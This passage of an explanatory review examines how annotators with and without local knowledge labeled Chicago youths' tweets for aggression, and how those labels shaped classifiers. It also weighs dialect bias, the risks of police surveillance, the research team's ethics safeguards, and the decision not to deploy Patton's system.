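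The evidence is strongest that the experts noticed something in hand gestures that the students missed. The team could have tested how much caution added to the disagreement by giving everyone the same definitions and asking separately what a post meant and whether an outreach worker should see it.

### When local knowledge lowers the threat

In another 2019 study, people with local knowledge saw less aggression. For *When Twitter Fingers Turn to Trigger Fingers*, Patton, Pyrooz and colleagues (2019) asked young men in Chicago with current or former gang ties to interpret 15 tweets. The study is about two gangs, but Barnes wrote all 15 tweets, and the researchers picked them because they looked threatening. The paper reports 17 participants but 31 interviews and 31 sets of ratings.

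The researchers scored each interpretation from 0 for venting to 3 for a direct threat, with insults and challenges in between. Eight of the 15 tweets averaged below 1. The tweet with the highest average, 2.3, was about bringing a crate of guns through "Lamron," a backward spelling of Normal, a street in a rival gang's territory. Twenty-one participants took it as a direct threat, but six thought it was a rap lyric, and one of them named a rapper he believed it came from. A tweet about the police killing of a friend divided participants more sharply, with 19 reading it as a direct threat and eight as venting.

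Participants who knew the lyrics were less likely to see a threat. The researchers had chosen tweets that looked threatening to them, so the study could show where outsiders see a threat that isn't there, but not where they miss a real one. The image tweets were not chosen for looking threatening, so comparing experts with students could show both kinds of mistake.

### High agreement on the text tweets

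Annotators agreed far more often on the team's text tweets. Chang and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.94 for aggression and 0.83 for loss on 3,000 tweets that two annotators each reviewed, before disagreements were resolved.

The 0.94 is not directly comparable with the students' 0.23 on images because the posts, the labeling tasks and the statistics all differed. The difference in statistics matters least, since the published percentages for the image tweets also give the students a kappa of about 0.23. In the labeling task, the text annotators used finer codes, such as insults, threats and bragging, which the team then combined into *aggression*. If one annotator called a tweet a threat and the other called it bragging, they still agreed on the final label.

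High agreement also does not mean the labels were correct, because annotators with the same training can share a mistake. When both students overlooked a hand sign, their blank boxes counted as agreement. Residents helped settle disagreements over text tweets, but a shared mistake causes no disagreement, so it would not have reached them that way. Chang and colleagues report no separate set of labels by residents that could expose such mistakes.

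### What a majority vote removes

Researchers often use a majority vote to get the single label that a classifier needs. Blandfort and colleagues found that at least one annotator marked 457 image tweets as aggressive, but a majority marked only 185. Voting therefore removed 60% of the aggression labels, compared with 22% for loss (from 397 to 308) and 27% for substance use (from 365 to 268).

The 185 tweets labeled aggressive probably include ties. If both experts marked a tweet as aggressive and neither student did, the vote was two to two, because a fifth annotator voted only when the students disagreed with each other. The students marked only about 124 tweets as aggressive between them, so the total could hardly have reached 185 unless the team counted ties as aggressive. Under a strict majority rule, two students who missed a hand sign would have blocked the label of two experts who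 recognized it.

Blandfort and colleagues therefore trained their classifier to treat a tweet as aggressive if any annotator had marked it as such. They wanted a filter for social workers and worried that a majority vote would miss important posts. As a result, nearly three-quarters of the tweets that the classifier was trained to treat as aggressive had been marked only by the experts. The rule also kept every label that came from an accidental click or from a student finding a middle finger disrespectful. It labeled more young people's posts as aggressive, which could harm the people who wrote them.

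### Sending disputed posts to experts

Experts' time is limited, so Patton and colleagues proposed a program that predicts which posts the two groups would read differently and sends those to the experts. They ordered the tweets by when they were annotated, trained a simple statistical model on the earliest ones and tested it on the rest. Trained on only 50 tweets, the model had an F1 of about 0.55 for predicting a conflict over any of the three codes. A baseline that used only the overall frequency of conflicts scored about 0.25.

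This result depends on people having already marked the hand gestures, guns and joints in every picture. A program that had to find them itself would do worse. Blandfort and colleagues' detector had an average precision of only 0.28 for hand gestures in the Twitter images and 0.13 for handguns. Adding the tweets' text made the predictions worse, because the model learned accidental patterns in it.

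Much of the model's success may also come from one clue, hand gestures. A rule that sent every tweet with a hand gesture to an expert would have caught about 240 of the 350 aggression conflicts, with an F1 of about 0.52. The comparison is rough, because the model also had to predict conflicts over loss and substance use, but the rule would be easier to explain to a community group.

### Keeping the disagreement in the data

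Researchers can also train a program on the disagreement. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe a competition in which 15 teams built systems for data on which annotators had disagreed, including posts that might be sarcastic or ironic. The two tasks were to predict the share of annotators who chose each label and to predict which label each annotator chose.

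The Chicago labels show why the second task matters. The share of annotators who marked a tweet as aggressive is 50% whether both experts and neither student marked it, or one expert and one student did. An outreach worker would need a record of who chose which label to know that both experts, who knew the neighborhood, saw a threat.

Language models can do the second task to some extent. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, found that a model shown examples of an annotator's past labels could effectively predict that person's new ones. A model might learn from these labels that a certain expert often marks hand signs as aggressive, but it would not learn from the labels alone that two groups had made peace last week.

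Extra reasoning does not necessarily help models predict how annotators will disagree. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared models trained to reason through problems that have one correct answer with conventional versions of the same models. On posts that strongly divided human annotators, the reasoning models came closer to the actual split in only 18% of comparisons. The models were from early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

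Nakamura and colleagues make the best recent case for replacing human annotators. They gave 13 language models the same texts and instructions as their three doctoral students. On the seven studies where the students agreed most, their average agreement with each other was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an agreement with them between 0.47 and 0.64. The models also tended to disagree with each other on the texts that divided the students. But the students could not look anything up or discuss difficult cases, so the study did not test the kind of knowledge the Chicago team hired residents for.

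Nakamura and colleagues suggest using disagreement among models to pick texts for human review. But if all the models missed the hand signs in the Chicago images, as both students did, no one would send those posts to a resident.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) notes that instructing a model to answer as a member of a named group can bring out the model's stereotypes of that group instead of its members' real judgments. The description of the group may also be too broad. "A Black woman in her twenties" fits both the outreach worker and one of the students, but the outreach worker marked at least 13.4% of the tweets as aggressive and the student at most 4.8%.

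## Whether labels made without context lead to harmful classifiers

Patton is concerned that people who don't know a community misread its posts, and that their misreadings become training labels. A misread lyric does little harm while it stays in a research dataset, but a classifier trained on such labels repeats the mistakes on far more posts than anyone could read, and police, schools or platforms act on the results. Frey and colleagues add that police departments and companies tend to keep such systems secret, so outsiders cannot check how much misunderstanding went into them.

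Researchers have documented parts of this chain separately, but none of the Chicago studies follows a misreading from an annotator to an arrest.

### From misreading to label

There is good evidence that outsiders misread these posts. Students overlooked hand signs, and residents recognized lyrics that looked like threats. In *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked experts to review the 329 tweets that the team had labeled *aggression* and note whether each label depended on an outside source, such as an earlier post, a news story or a slang dictionary. The experts could answer for 181 tweets, and 107 of those (59%) had needed an outside source. Twitter's access rules prevented many of the other checks.

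A similar misreading seems to have occurred in research meant for the police. In *Finding Street Gang Members on Twitter*, Balasuriya, Wijeratne and colleagues (2016) took a hashtag cursing "opps" as hatred of police officers, whereas Patton's team understood "opps" to mean rivals. The mistake may not have made any labels wrong, since the hashtag could lead to gang members' profiles either way, but it shows that outsiders can confidently misread a common word.

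Patton's argument usually concerns innocent posts that look threatening. In the image study, however, the students missed aggression that the experts saw. A classifier trained only on the students' labels would probably have flagged fewer young people than one trained on the experts' labels. A real threat could then have gone unanswered, which is a different harm from wrongly treating someone as a criminal.

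### From label to classifier

Studies of dialect provide the best evidence that classifiers pick up annotators' mistakes. Early work found problems even before labeling. In 2017, Blodgett and O'Connor showed that common tools were worse at identifying the language of tweets written in African American English than of tweets written in standard English (cited in Murthy, Caramanis and Rudra, 2023, *Understanding Lexical Biases When Identifying Gang-Related Social Media Communications*).

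*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarizes two 2019 studies of racial bias in hate-speech detection. Sap and colleagues found that features of African American English were correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets. Classifiers trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in that dialect. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found racial bias in all of them.

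Sap and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to one the Chicago team did not run. When they told annotators the likely dialect of a tweet, the annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so a small piece of context changed the labels. But offensiveness is not the same as a gang threat, and the Chicago experts' local knowledge often made them more likely to label a tweet as a threat.

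Dialect bias persists in language models. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American Language than on white mainstream English, and often scored the dialect lower. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six language models it tested favored standard English continuations even when the preceding text was in dialect. Grammar triggered this preference more strongly than other features did.

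Some of the bias may enter before anyone labels anything. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that filters disproportionately remove African American Language from training data, where it makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major datasets. Better annotation would not restore the removed text. The paper also cites evidence that systems for detecting harmful content disproportionately flag the dialect.

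These findings make Patton's account of labels and classifiers plausible for Chicago, but preferring "I'm going to" to "Imma" is very different from mistaking a joke for a threat. The Chicago team never trained a classifier on human labels made without context, so the size of the effect on its own data is unknown.

### From post to punishment

Authorities act on social media posts, sometimes with severe consequences. In 2012, New York police arrested Jelani Henry, a young Black man from Harlem, on two counts of attempted murder. Prosecutors cited his photos and his "likes" on gang members' Facebook posts as evidence that he belonged to a violent gang. He spent 19 months in jail on Rikers Island, nine of them in solitary confinement, before prosecutors dropped the charges without explanation.

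In 2014, New York police arrested 103 alleged gang members in Harlem after four years of monitoring social media. A study of seven gang conspiracy indictments there found that close to half of the evidence came from social media. Patton compares such monitoring to stop-and-frisk, in which police stopped and searched pedestrians, most of them Black or Latino. A federal court ruled New York's use of the practice unconstitutional in 2013.

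The comparison also concerns whose posts the police read. Dylann Roof, a white man, published a racist manifesto online before he killed nine people in a Black church in Charleston in 2015, but the police had not been watching him. Better labels would not fix that kind of failure, because a classifier can only label posts that someone has chosen to collect.

Chicago's police later expanded their own monitoring by setting up a 20-person unit to review public posts around the clock, according to KUNC's *Police monitoring of social media sparks concerns in black and brown communities* (2020). Schools also make such judgments. In their study of annotators, Patton and colleagues cite the researcher danah boyd's account of a Black high school student who, they say, lost a place at Yale because of Facebook images that someone had linked to gangs.

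People made the judgments in Henry's case and the student's, so the two cases show that misreading can cause harm, but not that a classifier adds to it. Blandfort and colleagues describe an algorithm that Chicago used to try to predict who would shoot someone or be shot. Critics objected to its secrecy and to its possible use of data such as prior convictions, which may reflect racial bias. This example is closer to the danger Patton describes, but the critics were concerned about biased criminal records rather than misread posts.

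### A classifier that relied on "a" and "on"

Patton, McKeown and other researchers worked with Zhong to examine how Chang's classifier reached its decisions. The team had labeled the classifier's training data using CASM, so if careful labels were enough, the classifier should have based its decisions on sensible grounds.

The researchers hid one word of a tweet at a time and measured how much the program's confidence in the label *aggression* changed:

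influence of a word = confidence with the word − confidence without it

Zhong and colleagues measured the influence of each word in the 419 tweets that the program classified as aggressive. Curses and words such as "dead" often had the most influence, as expected. But "a" had the most influence in 15 tweets and "on" in 24, and each came second in others. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the program relied heavily on such words in more than 10% of cases. To check the method, they removed the least influential word from each tweet and measured again. The most influential word stayed the same in 379 of the 419 tweets.

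They then inserted "a" or "on" into the labeled tweets and, for each word, kept the 800 results that a language model trained on the community's tweets rated most natural. Adding "a" changed the classifier's prediction to *aggression* for about 3% of the 800 tweets, and adding "on" did so for about 5%.

The altered tweets did not read quite like real ones. The experts were shown 18 altered and 18 real tweets and identified 25 of the 36 correctly, where guessing would average 18. They called seven of the altered tweets natural, compared with 14 of the real ones. Some of the flips may therefore be due to odd phrasing, but a stray "a" still doesn't justify labeling someone aggressive.

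The likely cause is the small number of aggressive tweets. With only 329 examples, a word can appear in them more often by chance, and the program cannot distinguish these coincidences from real patterns. A simpler model that the researchers used to find suspicious words gave "saturday" slightly more weight than "glock," and "buses" slightly more than "snitching." The program may also have linked "on" to aggression because the word appears in real insults, such as "smokin on" followed by a dead rival's name. If so, it applied a pattern that holds for one phrase to every use of the word.

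### Teaching the program which words matter

Zhong's team had the experts mark the smallest set of words that made each tweet aggressive. The experts found such words in 274 of the 329 tweets, and the labels for the rest depended on context.

The researchers then trained a new neural network that reads a tweet in order and gives each word an attention weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. If the experts had marked *d* words, the ideal weight was 1/*d* for each marked word and zero for every other. During training, the network tried to reduce a combined penalty:

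total penalty = penalty for wrong labels + 4 × penalty for attention away from the marked words

The marks barely changed macro F1, the usual score. The new network scored 69.8, compared with 69.4 when the researchers reran Chang's classifier. The marks had a much larger effect on which words influenced the classifications. In 69% of the tweets the new network classified as aggressive, the most influential word was one the experts had marked, up from 54%.

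The next table gives the average number of tweets, out of 800, that changed to *aggression* when the researchers inserted each word.

| Inserted word | Blevins and colleagues' classifier | Chang and colleagues' classifier | New network without marks | New network with marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 44.2 | 26.6 | 16.2 | 13.5 |
| on | 121.0 | 36.0 | 40.3 | 23.2 |
| da | 37.4 | 8.5 | 21.5 | 12.4 |
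| into | 117.7 | 21.7 | 26.9 | 10.3 |
| of | 36.8 | 19.2 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| that | 74.5 | 7.5 | 13.1 | 9.0 |

Compared with Chang's classifier, wrongful flips fell for four of the six words and rose slightly for "da" and "that." The total fell by a third, which is an improvement but not the "drastic" reduction in bias that the researchers report. Chang's classifier also had a different design, so the fairest comparison is with the new network trained without marks. Compared with that version, flips fell for all six words, and F1 for aggression rose from 38.4 to 43.0.

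The experts had instructions to leave out words with little meaning, such as "on", so their marks could not show where "on" was part of an insult. Marking single words also cannot capture some reasons. One tweet attacked people who shout for a prisoner's release but never send him money, and no single word in it conveys that accusation.

One of Chang's additions, the author's past contact with anyone the tweet mentioned, counted more toward *aggression* in tweets where the experts had also relied on the relationship. The program was therefore using some context much as the experts did, even though the word "on" misled it.

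Labels made without context may well produce harmful classifiers, but so can labels made with context. This classifier learned a bad rule from carefully researched examples, and its overall scores did not reveal the problem.

### Labels that the experts no longer trusted

While marking words, the experts disputed 39 of the 329 aggression labels, or 12%. One of the disputed tweets cursed the system and the police and ended with a sad emoji. Someone close to the author had just been arrested on a drug charge, and on a second look the experts thought *loss* was the better label.

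Zhong's team kept the old labels so that its scores could be compared with Chang's. A classifier that agreed with the experts' revised judgment on those tweets would therefore have scored lower. The experts also marked only tweets already labeled *aggression*, so their review could not reveal any threats among the 3,873 tweets labeled *other*.

The paper never explains who these experts were. They consulted online dictionaries and Reddit threads and came to understand the Twitter users better over time. That sounds more like SAFElab's social work researchers than Chicago residents, but it isn't conclusive. The 39 disputed labels are good evidence that careful readers change their minds, but they don't show that residents overruled the researchers.

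### When accuracy helps the police

A more accurate classifier is not always safer for the people it labels. It could help a gang detective learn which marijuana slang insults a dead rival or which hand sign shows contempt. The experts marked far more posts as aggressive than the students did, so a system that followed their judgment could also put more young people on a police list.

Patton's team recognized this danger. In 2017 Patton still recommended that police departments work with academics and communities to put posts in context. A year later, Frey and colleagues explained why the team would share its data and methods with violence prevention groups instead of police. Police monitoring and street stops had already led to disproportionate contact and incarceration for people of color. Outreach groups also depend on residents' trust that talking to them will not lead to an arrest, and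 the team needed those groups to find its experts.

The team's safeguards protect the young people only in part:

- **Annotators:** The students agreed to work in private, leave out private accounts and keep their notes separate from identifying information. SAFElab's ethics guidelines mention a signed agreement for all annotators only as something the lab is considering.
- **Quoted tweets:** The team rewords them so that nobody can find them through a search. This protects people from readers of the papers, but not from police who monitor Twitter directly.
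- **Data:** Zhong's team shares the experts' marks only with researchers who sign an agreement on their intended use. Blandfort's team withheld its tweets but planned to release the clues extracted from them, including words and word pairs. Unless the team disguised the words, someone could piece together much of a short tweet.
- **Police:** The guidelines say that the lab does not "currently" share datasets with law enforcement, and that it will keep reviewing the practice with its community partners.
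- **Consent:** After the young people left its requests unanswered, the team went ahead without their consent. The guidelines call individual consent "unreasonable to expect" and propose asking families or the community, though neither can easily speak for a teenager who might object.

Others could still copy the method, because the papers describe it in detail and Zhong's code is public. A police department with its own data could hire former gang members and follow the same steps.

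### Performance and surveillance

Sociologists also question whether the posts mean what they appear to mean. Elijah Anderson described a "code of the street" under which young people in violent neighborhoods act tough to stay safe. If they do the same online, much of what a classifier labels as aggression is self-protection. The Chicago findings partly support this, since young men with gang ties read many of Barnes's most threatening-looking tweets as venting.

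Patton and colleagues, including the sociologist Jeffrey Lane, reply in their case study of Barnes that online insults and threats have led to serious injuries and killings. Both views can be true, because a boast may be pure performance for its author and still provoke a rival. But if most such posts lead to nothing, even an accurate aggression classifier will mainly identify people who were never going to hurt anyone. That matters less if an outreach worker calls them than if the police open a file on them.

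Other critics object to the monitoring itself, however accurate it is. The Chicago Reporter calls surveillance of communities of color "a digital stop-and-frisk" by a system that already regards them as suspicious. Patton agrees when the police do the monitoring. In 2020 he warned that monitoring would become the new stop-and-frisk if not done right. *Recommendations to End Virtual Stop and Frisk Policing on Social Media* (Patton, Darkwa and Anguiano, 2021) described a virtual version of the practice as already in place.

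Patton defends outreach on the grounds that it offers help instead of punishment. That does not fully answer the critics, because the young people in the Chicago data never agreed to let anyone watch them, even to help. His later idea of writing online safety rules with young people comes closer.

### Finding gang members and finding people to help

Balasuriya's classifier shows how the same kind of data can serve the police. The research team, which had some funding from the US Bureau of Justice Assistance, collected 400 profiles that it judged to belong to gang members and 2,865 others. It based these judgments on guns, cash, hand signs and language, and believed that "any reasonable analyst" would agree. But it took care to include 865 people who used similar language without appearing to be in gangs, such as members' friends and relatives.

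The best version had an F1 of 0.7755 and wrongly flagged about 1.3% of the profiles labeled as nonmembers. A larger share of its flags would be wrong in ordinary use, because gang members made up about 13% of the profiles in that test and would be much rarer outside it. If they were 1% of 10,000 profiles, the program would find about 70 of the 100 members and wrongly flag about 126 other people. Nearly two-thirds of its flags would be wrong, even if every original label was right.

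Murthy and colleagues criticize labeling people without context. They describe a user whose profile mentioned the Bloods, a well-known gang, and had photos of someone with a stack of money. The Bloods were not on a list of gangs in the user's likely area, and the captions suggested that the user missed the person in the photos.

Their own classifier looks for people affected by gang violence who might need counseling or other care. They trained it on about 4,300 tweets by or connected with Barnes, another murdered Chicago teenager, Lamanta Reese, and people close to them. For comparison, they used about 48,000 random tweets from Chicago. They labeled tweets by the writer's social circle, without reading them to judge whether the writer needed help, so the classifier may have learned only how that circle writes. When the researchers examined one version, the words it relied on most were also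 more common in tweets associated with African American English. The classifier could therefore be more likely to flag a Black Chicagoan with no connection to gang violence.

The researchers also tried a filter that flagged any tweet containing a word from the two lists that Chang's annotators had compiled. The lists include ordinary words such as "play," "day" and "home," and the filter matched them without the annotators' knowledge of context. At most 17% of the flagged tweets came from the people the researchers were looking for.

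Murthy's team avoided any claim of gang membership, hoping this would keep its results from implying guilt. But the police would be interested in a list of people close to gang violence, whatever it was called. Who receives the list and what they are allowed to do with it matter more than the classifier's purpose.

### Whether anyone used Patton's system

Patton's classifier appears never to have gone into use. In Verizon's *Using AI and the human eye to spot social media posts*, an interview from about 2021, he said that he had set out to intervene in real time when young people's posts raised concern. "We have not engaged because of the ethics," he said. "We're not deploying, we're creating conversations." He also suggested that AI might be bad at identifying violent language but good at finding resources for people. SAFElab's current description of its work mentions no deployed classifier.

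The decision spared young people in Chicago from the system's false alarms. It also means nobody knows whether outreach workers would have caught those errors, or whether a flagged post would ever have helped them prevent a shooting.
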